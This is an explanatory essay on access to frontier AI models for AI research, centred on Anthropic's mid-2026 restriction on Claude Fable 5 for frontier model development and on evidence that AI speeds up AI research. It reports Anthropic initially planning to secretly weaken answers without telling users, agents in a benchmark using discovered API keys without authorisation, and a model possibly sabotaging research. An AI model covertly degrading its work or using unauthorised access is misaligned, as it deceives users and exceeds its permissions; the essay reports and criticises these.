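# Who May Use Frontier AI Models for Research: Rival Companies, Wealthy Users and the Case for Open Access

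## Who uses frontier models to build other models, and how access is limited

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Very few companies can train one, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A model's provider, the company that trains it and sells or grants access to it, sets the terms on which everyone else can use it. Many customers want help with software or documents, but some, including the provider's own competitors, want help with AI research, including building new models.

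In June 2026, Anthropic restricted the use of its new model Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI development, and many outside researchers objected. The issue is whether a provider should let anyone who pays use its best model for AI research, including rivals with billions of dollars, or choose who may. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the release, argues that Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to want others to use its models to develop frontier models. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, an article from the American think tank Brookings, comes closer to the opposite view. It focuses on start-ups that pay for a model and then find the provider competing with them, and it argues for a ban on unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service.

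### Using one model to improve another

Outsiders usually use a frontier model through an API, a paid connection that lets their software send requests to a model on the provider's servers and receive answers. They do not get the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which would let them run and alter it without anyone's permission. Developers can still do a good deal with the answers alone.

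The most direct method is distillation, which RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) defines as training a new model on the outputs of a more capable one. A developer sends many prompts to the stronger model (the "teacher"), stores the answers, and trains another model (the "student") to produce similar ones. The technique itself is legitimate. Labs distil their own large models into cheaper ones and let outside developers distil for products that do not compete, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* explains. Disputes arise when a rival company trains the student. American companies mostly accuse Chinese ones, but American developers apparently use Chinese models too. According to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026),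 the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data for its model Inkling with several other models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

A developer can also use the frontier model as an engineer. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for post-training, the stage that turns a raw "base" model into a useful assistant. An AI agent was given a small base model, a test on which to improve it, internet access, one H100 (an Nvidia data-centre chip) and ten hours, but no starter code or data. In one logged session, Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at short programming tasks. Claude measured a starting score of zero, searched the web for a dataset and wrote a training script that filtered out leaked test questions. Its first training run was cut off by a time limit after more than five hours,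 so Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples and tried again, reaching a final score of 37.3%. The session took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in API fees, plus at most about $30 for the chip.

Across four base models and seven tests, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untouched base models and 51.1% for the versions tuned by the developers' own teams. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the base models to 18.1% without training, so the agent's gain is less impressive than it looks. On narrow targets, though, agents sometimes beat the developers' tuned versions. One brought Gemma to 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own tuned version scores 67%. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) later reported 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 under the same budget. These results are all for small models, each tuned for a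 single test, and training a frontier model is a far larger job.

The third use is to have the stronger model make or grade training material. It can write exercises for the student, or it can score the student's repeated attempts at a task, and further training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Grading by a model is most useful where no answer key exists. Rank and colleagues checked mathematics by exact match but had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judge creative writing and medical conversations. They used the scores to measure performance, but a developer could use similar scores for training. In practice the three uses overlap. Some agents in Rank and colleagues' experiments came across API keys and used them, without authorisation, to generate synthetic training data from another model, so a task that began as engineering became something close to distillation.

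Researchers who want to study a frontier model, rather than use it as a tool, need more than its answers. The forum post *Model access for third parties* says they would want to train the model further, inspect its internal states, and write the opening of its reply themselves. A provider can allow generous ordinary use without granting any of this access.

### Why computing power multiplies the value of access

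Suppose a frontier model suggests a change to a training script that cuts computing time by a fifth. A student training on one chip for thirty days would save six days, worth $432 at $3 per chip per hour. A company using 20,000 chips for the same thirty days would save $8.64 million. Both would pay the same few cents for the suggestion. The company can also test thousands of such suggestions side by side and keep the ones that work, while the student has to pick one without knowing whether it will work.

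*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model in which an AI model's performance depends on how much its developer spends on computing power for training ("compute"). Improvements in hardware and algorithms have two effects. A given level of performance gets cheaper to reach (the "access effect"). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys better performance (the "performance effect"). If all developers receive the same improvement, small developers reach last year's frontier, but the biggest spenders have already moved past it. The exception is a task with a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little room for any developer to stay ahead.

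The assumption that everybody receives the same improvement may overstate what small developers gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained language models of various sizes using both the older LSTM design and the Transformer, which replaced it. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one, so it helped developers more when they trained bigger models. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold from the innovations they reviewed, compared with perhaps 20-fold for a very small training run. I trust the direction of this result more than its size, because their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters and the extrapolation is sensitive to the fitted curve.

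At the frontier, money spent on chips seems to matter more than know-how. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the advance there to a nearly 5,000-fold growth in training compute, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from algorithms that all developers share. But it also finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach a given capability. A borrowed technique may therefore be more useful to a firm that wants a good, cheap model than to one that wants the best model.

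How much open access helps labs with few chips depends on whether AI research assistance can substitute for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats compute for experiments, for running AI assistants and for training as separate inputs, and a shortage of any of them can hold up the rest. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when replacement is impossible and rises as it gets easier. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates it for research labour and compute, and gets 2.58 with one specification and roughly zero with another that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. If the higher figure is right, a poor lab could make up for its lack of hardware by renting many AI researchers through an API, so open access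 would narrow the gap. If the lower one is right, the extra ideas would have to wait for chips, and open access would favour the labs that have them. Recent news fits the lower figure somewhat better. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a report that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI delayed releases because it lacked chips. But Chinese labs also face tighter defences against distillation, so the two causes are hard to separate.

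University researchers have far fewer resources. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academics about their hardware in April 2024, when a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, cost $19,000. According to Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical respondent to that survey could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Resources still matter when access to a model is free. *After the Award* (2026), a study of programmes that grant academics the use of AI models, found that universities with procurement and security-review offices may handle awards routinely, while elsewhere the first researcher to receive one has to find or invent the procedure as the award runs down.

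### How providers and governments limit access

The limits described below all apply only when a provider keeps a model's weights to itself, which lets it withdraw a customer's access later. Publishing the weights for download, a practice known as open weights, removes that option, and Pilz and colleagues call such a release irreversible.

Limits by topic rely on classifiers, smaller automated systems that check whether a request or an answer falls in a restricted category. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards at release, lists classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts and frontier AI development. Anthropic's own apps notify the user and send a flagged request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, an arrangement called fallback. The API, by default, refuses the request and gives a reason.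 Classifiers also flag some harmless requests, and these errors are called false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was flagged during launch week.

Providers can limit access according to the user's identity. Under trusted access, a provider gives vetted users a version with fewer restrictions than the public one. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, with relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic released it only to selected partners. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would generalise this by allowing anonymous use of deliberately limited educational models, requiring registration for stronger research models, and vetting both the organisation and its purpose for frontier models.

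Country limits also depend on identity checks. According to *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, when the US government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, the company had to cut off everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were US persons.

Price is the least obvious limit on access. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) lists tiered pricing and subscriptions with usage caps among the standard ways to match demand to supply. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 launched at about twice the price of Opus 4.8. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that waiting for prices to fall does not help anyone who needs the best model, because last year's capabilities get cheaper while the newest keep getting more expensive. High prices restrict graduate students much more than competitors with billions to spend.

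Contracts can exclude competitors by name or by purpose. A competition clause in a provider's terms forbids using its model to build competing products or models. Anthropic has one, but acknowledges in its system card that some developers are willing to break it. The classifiers are partly intended for those developers.

Finally, a company can keep a model for internal use. Until recently outsiders lost little by this, because the public model was only weeks behind and nearly as good. *Model access for third parties* expects the delays to lengthen as governments and safety checks take more time. The post also points out that a fixed delay hurts more when progress accelerates. The harm depends on uplift, meaning how much better someone does a task with a model than with the other resources they have, and outsiders can miss more uplift in six weeks when progress is fast.

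### Three concerns that pull against each other

Concentration of power means that a few companies, governments or people hold capabilities that others cannot match or check. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) worries about both this and the loss of open research. He argues that top researchers should not have to join a handful of private companies to reach the frontier, and he wants a shared research commons with frontier-scale compute. Most restrictions are based on concern about misuse. Much of the knowledge at stake is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses, so a provider cannot simply remove the harmful part. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Gonzalez observes that people who share goals such as safety and democratic accountability end up in opposing camps over which danger to accept.

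Reserving the strongest model for vetted organisations keeps it from many people who would misuse it. It also tends to favour institutions that already have security departments and lawyers, and Tanabe (2026), in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, expects gaps in competitiveness between those with access and those without. Anthropic defends its ban on AI development work on safety grounds, saying it fears its model will speed up developers who lack comparable safeguards. The ban also protects Anthropic's lead, and a poorly targeted classifier can block academics as well as rivals.

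If a provider sells access to everyone on equal terms, researchers avoid vetting and the provider cannot block its competitors. But a company with 20,000 chips may gain so much more than a student with one GPU that the field ends up more concentrated than before. Releasing the weights openly lets outsiders study and alter a model without any provider's permission. It also lets malicious users strip out the safeguards, and the model cannot be recalled afterwards. The company can download the weights too, while the student may be unable to run the model at all.

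## Anthropic's limits on using Claude Fable 5 for AI development

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the launch post, Anthropic promised to notify users whenever a classifier for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation sent their request to Claude Opus 4.8. The 319-page system card added a fourth restricted subject, "frontier LLM development" (LLMs are large language models, such as Claude). On this subject, Anthropic would deliberately weaken Fable 5's help without telling the user.

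### The hidden limit and its reversal

Anthropic gave three examples of the work it meant. Pretraining pipelines are the software that feeds a new model enormous amounts of text in the first stage of training. Distributed training infrastructure lets thousands of chips train one model together. ML (machine learning) accelerators are the specialised chips themselves.

The original passage, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, also named some methods of weakening the answers: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Prompt modification changes the text of a request before the model processes it. A steering vector is a set of numbers that engineers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, often an add-on, so that a provider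 can alter a model's behaviour with little computing. With any of these methods, the user would have received an ordinary-looking answer with no sign that a better one existed.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If every organisation sent the same number of requests, the limit would affect about 30% of requests from that 0.1%. Organisations that train models probably send far more requests than average, so the real percentage would be lower. Still, a lab working mainly on training code could have run into the limit constantly, while almost all other customers never encountered it.

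Outside researchers noticed the passage within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports anger from open-source developers and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Late on Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limit visible. It revised the system card to match on 11 June. A flagged request now triggers the same visible fallback as one about biology or cybersecurity. The restriction itself stayed in place, as Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* pointed out.

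The new arrangement also helps people who run Claude unattended. The API's refusals include a machine-readable category, so developers can have their programs retry with another model, or ask Anthropic to switch to Opus automatically and record the switch in the reply. Someone who leaves an agent working overnight can then see which steps the weaker model did.

Anthropic had already had trouble building the hidden version, which quietly made the model worse at one subject. According to the system card, early prototypes made Claude fail repeatedly at reasoning, and staff saw signs of apparent distress in its output. The version Anthropic launched no longer increased those signs. When staff later interviewed Mythos 5 about the two designs, its answers favoured the visible one, which sends requests to a weaker model, though it still expressed some concerns.

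### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason was the fear of speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, which it had described four months earlier. Its *Risk Report* (2026) listed several ways its work might speed up competitors. They could distil its models, or learn its methods from leaks and from studying how the models behave. Anthropic's commercial success could also attract more investment into AI, and its large orders for computing power could lead suppliers to build more of it. The list did not include a competitor asking Claude to write training code. By June Anthropic had added that route, arguing that recent models could speed up their own development.

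In the February report, Anthropic gives arguments for and against faster AI development and says it is not obvious which are stronger. Acceleration leaves less time to improve safeguards and to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous. It also gives the rest of society less time to adapt and regulate. But it may preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. It may also mean that very advanced AI comes from today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and that it arrives before hardware becomes so plentiful that progress gets even faster.

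Even if faster AI progress is not bad in general, the June limit can still be justified on the narrower ground that helping careless developers is bad. But the classifier flags requests by subject, so a lab with excellent safeguards gets the same treatment as one with none. Anthropic was setting up a trusted access programme for biology, but its explanation of the AI development limit describes nothing similar. If weak safeguards elsewhere were its only concern, one would expect it to give developers some way to show that theirs are strong.

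Anthropic exempts itself from the limits, although its own use of the model also advances the frontier. Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, proposed the opposite rule, under which only the leading lab would have to stop using its best model for frontier research.

The system card gives a second safety reason in its analysis of what might happen if Claude itself behaved badly. A model with goals its developers did not intend could sabotage the research of a company that relied on it. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but believes most of the risk lies in use by other frontier developers, where it is much less able to monitor the model. It counts the limit as a moderate protection because the limit reduces those developers' incentive to use Fable 5 for serious research.

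This argument supports the limit only weakly. Anthropic's tests found that Opus 4.8 and the model behind Fable 5 behave about equally well overall, so a competitor that accepts the fallback is still relying on a model with similar faults. The risk falls only if the competitor uses Claude less. During the two days when the limit was hidden, Anthropic itself did something close to what the analysis warned of, since Claude would have given a competitor's engineers worse answers than it could have, without telling them. On 11 June, Anthropic removed the original card's footnote on the alignment of models under the hidden limit as no longer relevant.

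The remaining reason is to enforce the competition clause against companies that would ignore it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, provides some evidence that such companies exist. One of the misuse cases Anthropic disrupted involved illicit distillation from a Fable or Mythos-class model. However, this is little evidence that a limit on development work is needed, because Fable 5 had a separate classifier for distillation.

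Anthropic kept the limits secret because visible limits take longer to build. Users can probe them for gaps, so they have to be more robust.

### Objections to the secrecy

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and until recently led work at the research institute AI2, made the most detailed case against the hidden limit. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, written on the day of the release, he says he can no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He accepts that Anthropic may restrict biology and cybersecurity, and calls the company consistent for doing so openly. He cannot understand why it treated AI research differently, and asks why it did not build a classifier that downgrades such requests, which Anthropic announced a day later.

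His complaint about trust matters because a weakened answer can mislead a researcher as well as being less useful. Suppose a doctoral student asks why a small language model stops improving halfway through training. The cause is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The student gets a weakened answer that wrongly identifies the data as the cause, and spends two weeks cleaning it. If the student knew that a weaker model had answered, they could ask elsewhere or check the advice more carefully. Otherwise, they may give up on a method that works, and perhaps report in a paper that it failed.

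Secrecy could also have made tests of the model inaccurate. Outside groups test how well frontier models do AI research, partly so that governments and the public know how fast progress might become. A tester whose tasks triggered the hidden limit would have unknowingly measured a weakened Fable 5 and published results that understated the model's ability at the kind of work that worried Anthropic.

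Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Engadget notes that users worried they had paid for a model that did not do what they expected.

The hidden limit would also have reduced the user reports that providers rely on to correct their classifiers. People complain when they see a silly refusal. Understanding AI's question about protein, for example, was at first refused but was getting a normal answer by the time the article appeared. If the model had merely given a slightly worse explanation of protein, nobody would have known to report it. Outsiders would also have had no good way to notice if Anthropic gradually widened the limit.

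Even people who accept the restriction objected to the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the secrecy a serious mistake that Anthropic fixed within 48 hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning work without telling the user.

The reversal dealt with most of this. With a notice, the student knows to be careful, the tester knows to discard the run, and anyone affected can complain. The reversal does less for confidence in Anthropic, because users still depend on the company's word that it makes no other hidden adjustments. Goldman recalls that earlier in 2026 developers had complained of quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that made it perform worse. Anthropic did disclose the hidden limit itself on the day of release, and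 outsiders might have taken a long time to discover it. But it put the disclosure in the system card and left it out of the launch post's list of restricted subjects, where most customers would have looked.

### Objections to the restriction itself

A user who hits the visible limit gets Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software repairs, Anthropic reports 80% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a more demanding programming test, the scores are 29.3% and 13.4%. There is also a gap in work close to the restricted kind. Anthropic asked its models to speed up the training of a small language model, and over roughly 30 attempts each, Mythos 5 (Fable 5 with fewer safeguards) averaged a 70-fold speed-up and Opus 4.8 a 33-fold one. Some of that difference arises because Opus 4.8 tends to stop after one round of improvements, which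 a persistent user could partly correct by asking for more.

The fallback, Opus 4.8, is nonetheless a strong model. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on both programming tests and came within a point of it on another test, Terminal-Bench. This weakens the case against Anthropic, because a researcher blocked by the limit still has a tool about as good as the best that a competitor sold in June. It also weakens the case for Anthropic, because a reckless developer has the same tool and can be slowed only by the margin between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

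Mowshowitz thinks the restriction is legitimate even if Anthropic's motive is partly commercial. Willison (2026) welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. He had earlier found the talk of AI improving itself "pretty science-fiction", and disliked the idea of a company slowing down research that conflicted with its own goals.

Mowshowitz and Willison are partly answering different questions. Mowshowitz defends Anthropic's right to choose whom it helps, a right most companies have with regard to competitors. Willison asks whether researchers are better off when Anthropic exercises that right, and one can accept the right and still think they are not. Mowshowitz's defence also has a drawback for Anthropic, because if commercial motives are enough to justify the limit, outsiders can learn nothing from it about how seriously the company takes safety.

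Ball's larger worry was credibility. He wrote that the episode greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs", and he could be right even if Anthropic's motives were pure. The evidence about those motives is mixed. The limit makes no exception for careful developers and does not apply to Anthropic's own staff, and the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release. But Anthropic wrote about accelerating other developers in February, well before it had this limit to defend, and it sells a model almost as good to anyone for the same work.

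"Monopolistic" is also an odd word for the limit, because the largest rivals, OpenAI and Google, can easily work around it by using their own frontier models. The limit most hurts developers who have no such model, such as Lambert, who builds open models for a living and needs help with pretraining pipelines. Notice of the fallback lets him trust the answers he gets, but he still cannot use the best model for the central part of his work. The limit therefore probably does little to protect Anthropic's position against its two main competitors, and more to keep everyone else slightly behind all three companies.

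Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that the limits could hinder medical research. He imagined Claude turning down people who work on AI for cancer, or becoming "a bit dumb" when asked about AI for Alzheimer's disease. Most such work lies well outside the restricted subject as Anthropic describes it. A hospital team that trains a small model to find tumours in scans, for example, does not need a frontier pretraining pipeline. But if a group trains a very large model on protein sequences, its code for feeding in data and coordinating chips may look much like the code behind a chatbot, and a classifier could easily confuse the two.

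The separate biology limit is a bigger obstacle for medical researchers than the limit on AI development. Anthropic concedes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. Neyshabur was therefore right that Fable 5 was failing medical researchers, though the AI development limit is probably only a small part of the reason. His broader claim that concentrating such capabilities slows science does not depend on this example.

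The protein model illustrates a general difficulty with restricting "frontier LLM development". "Frontier" refers mainly to a project's scale, which a request often doesn't reveal. A student with a university cluster and an engineer testing a small piece of an enormous system could both ask, in identical words, why a training job hangs when it moves from eight chips to sixteen. The engineer's company gains far more from the answer, as in the earlier example of the student and the 20,000 chips, but the classifier's decision has to be based on the question.

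Anthropic's classifiers are especially likely to flag AI safety research. Some safety researchers change pretraining data to see whether a safer model results. Others train small models to misbehave so that they can test ways of detecting it. Still others study how models compute their answers, which requires much of the same software as building them. A classifier that errs towards caution will flag some of these researchers, including those who might develop the safeguards that Anthropic says other developers lack. Anthropic says that its classifiers are narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research, but admits that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner.

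### Why most flags may be wrong

Accuracy figures for a classifier can mislead when its target is very rare. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000,000 requests to a model are real frontier development, and the classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,000 requests wrongly and 90 correctly, even though it is an excellent classifier by most standards.

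| Requests | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real frontier development | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Everything else | 999,900 | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,090 | about 998,910 |

About 90 flags are right and 1,000 are wrong, so a flagged user has about an 8% chance of doing frontier development. Harmless requests outnumber the others by almost 10,000 to one, so even a very small error rate among them produces many wrong flags. Catching the ten missed cases would barely change that 8%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 wrong flags, and nearly half of all flags would be right.

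Anthropic's estimate for the hidden version was 0.03% of traffic, or 300 flags per million requests, far fewer than the 1,090 in the example. But that total doesn't show how many flags were correct. If 100 requests per million were real frontier development and the classifier caught 90, the other 210 flags would be mistakes. If 300 were real and it caught 270, only 30 flags would be mistakes. Anthropic removed the estimate when it revised the card, which makes sense because it also warned users to expect more false positives while it refined the visible version.

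The mistakes would also fall unevenly, since people asking for a recipe or a cover letter are unlikely to trigger this classifier. Suppose that 10,000 of the million requests in the example come from academics who train small models, and that all 1,000 wrong flags fall on them. The academics would lose the better model on one request in ten, while the provider could truthfully report an error rate of 0.1%.

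Results from ordinary programming show how much the fallback rate depends on who is using the model. Anthropic's launch post said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback of any kind. Yet when Anthropic ran the model on Terminal-Bench, a set of realistic tasks carried out by typing commands into a computer, 20.9% of attempts hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Cybersecurity filters may well account for most of those refusals, because many programming tasks partly resemble hacking. The pattern would be similar for AI development, where a filter that the average customer never notices can interrupt specialists constantly.

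How much a wrong flag matters depends on what the provider does next. If the user only gets a somewhat weaker answer and a notice, a provider might tolerate ten wrong flags for every right one, but it could not reasonably close accounts on such evidence. It might do better to look for accounts with hundreds of related flags over several weeks, because a company building a frontier model will keep asking about the subject. This approach would probably spare more academics but miss some of the developers Anthropic most wants to stop, since they could spread the work over many accounts.

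### Later versions of the limit

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's next model of this class, is dated 1 September 2026. Its summary and introduction give biology and cybersecurity as examples of areas covered by extra safeguards, and do not mention AI development. The card also has no section on novel safeguards, which is where the June card explained the limit. These omissions do not show that Anthropic dropped the limit, because the June summary also named only biology and cybersecurity while the limit was in force.

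According to the September introduction, vetted life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in their field, and Anthropic planned to add a similar route for security specialists. The introduction does not announce one for people who build AI models. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Its classifiers can therefore become more precise over time, but Anthropic does not claim the same improvement for AI development.

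Understanding AI judged in June that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, even after the reversal. That comparison covered the filters as a whole, so a competitor with looser filters overall could still restrict AI development. The reversal made it easier to tell whether Anthropic's own models restrict it. If the limit still applies in the form that Anthropic adopted in June, a researcher who asks for help with a pretraining pipeline will get a notice or a refusal that gives the reason.

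## How much frontier models speed up AI research, and what that does to a lead

Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with AI development because it feared speeding up other developers. Its critics objected partly because they expected to fall behind without that help. Both sides assume that the best model makes AI research substantially faster. By late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence on this, but most of it compares research with AI to research without AI. The access dispute is about the smaller difference between working with the best model and working with the next best, and there is much less evidence on that.

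The most direct way to measure how much frontier models speed up research would be to give some researchers the best model, withhold it from others and compare their progress. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has run similar trials with programmers, comparing tasks done with and without AI. In February 2026 METR said these trials had become unreliable because more developers were refusing to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. In addition, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trials therefore miss the people and tasks that AI probably helps most.

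Surveys, by contrast, probably overstate how much AI helps. When METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The median answer for speed was 3 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

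### How much work the agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI totalled the hours its coding agents ran, counted every eight hours as a workday, and compared the result with its staff's workdays. For example, a researcher who runs four agents for 6.2 hours each uses 24.8 agent-hours, or 3.1 agent-workdays. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the staff's.

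This figure measures running time, so an agent that spends an afternoon on a hopeless idea adds as much to it as one that spends an afternoon fixing a serious bug. OpenAI's other figures are more informative about results. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January at tasks of similar difficulty, but more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, but the company also had far more computing power by then, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

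OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these numbers suggest, because the work that agents do badly takes up a growing share of everyone's time. Suppose coding fills half of a researcher's week and AI makes it eight times as fast, while the other half stays the same. A project that took 100 hours would then take about 56, so research would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put that figure into several economic models and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagree. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful and the code as concise as before. If Claude writes twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold increase in code represents only a fourfold increase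 in work done.

This way of working is also expensive. According to OpenAI's figures, the median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to at least $150,000 for the median researcher and $1.75 million for each of the heaviest users. A university group with no cloud budget could have the same right to use the model and still get very little of the speed-up.

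### How long a task the models can handle

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR titled one of its reports *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was above the earlier trend, which was already exponential. But individual estimates are very uncertain. Understanding AI pointed out that METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Even with a long horizon, a lab can't hand over days of work without checking the results, since the model fails half the time on tasks of that length.

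Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests badly overstate what models do in real work, which is messier and harder to grade. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Even if he is right about how much models can do in real work, the case for access may remain largely intact, because a researcher who has to correct an agent twice a day can still save a great deal of time with it.

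### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was low. METR reviewed the report in May and found the case poorly supported, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the rate at which capabilities improve. The June system card for Mythos 5 reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace, and Anthropic's August risk report again put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.

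METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 of its staff, and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR compared how fast an index of many benchmark scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement, which also drew on interviews and confidential data, was less precise. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3.

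A faster rise in the index does not show that AI caused it. Epoch AI had found an earlier acceleration that seemed to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can therefore speed up the rise without AI doing any of the research. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the later acceleration. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. The later acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, which is consistent with that guess.

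The philosopher Toby Ord reads the same scores differently. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump, and that allowing for this jump, the pace has risen by a factor of only about 1.4. According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were just the part Anthropic let it publish. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the reply may be correct, but outsiders can't check it.

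Staff estimates were far higher than any of these. People using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already criticized an earlier survey of this kind, asking what the question was and how long people spent answering it. The 12-fold figure is hard to believe as a measure of research progress. The doubling is more interesting because few other figures compare a top model with its predecessor, but it depends on the same rough impressions.

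Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's report. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. A day later, it told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the two statements are compatible because the filing relied on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The June finding therefore no longer describes where Anthropic thinks it stands.

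Anthropic's and OpenAI's measurements suggest that frontier models probably speed up research substantially inside those two companies. The measurements are weaker evidence of how much a customer gains. METR studied a company that used unreleased models, enormous computing power and its own methods, none of which a customer with an API account has.

### What a speed-up does to a three-month lead

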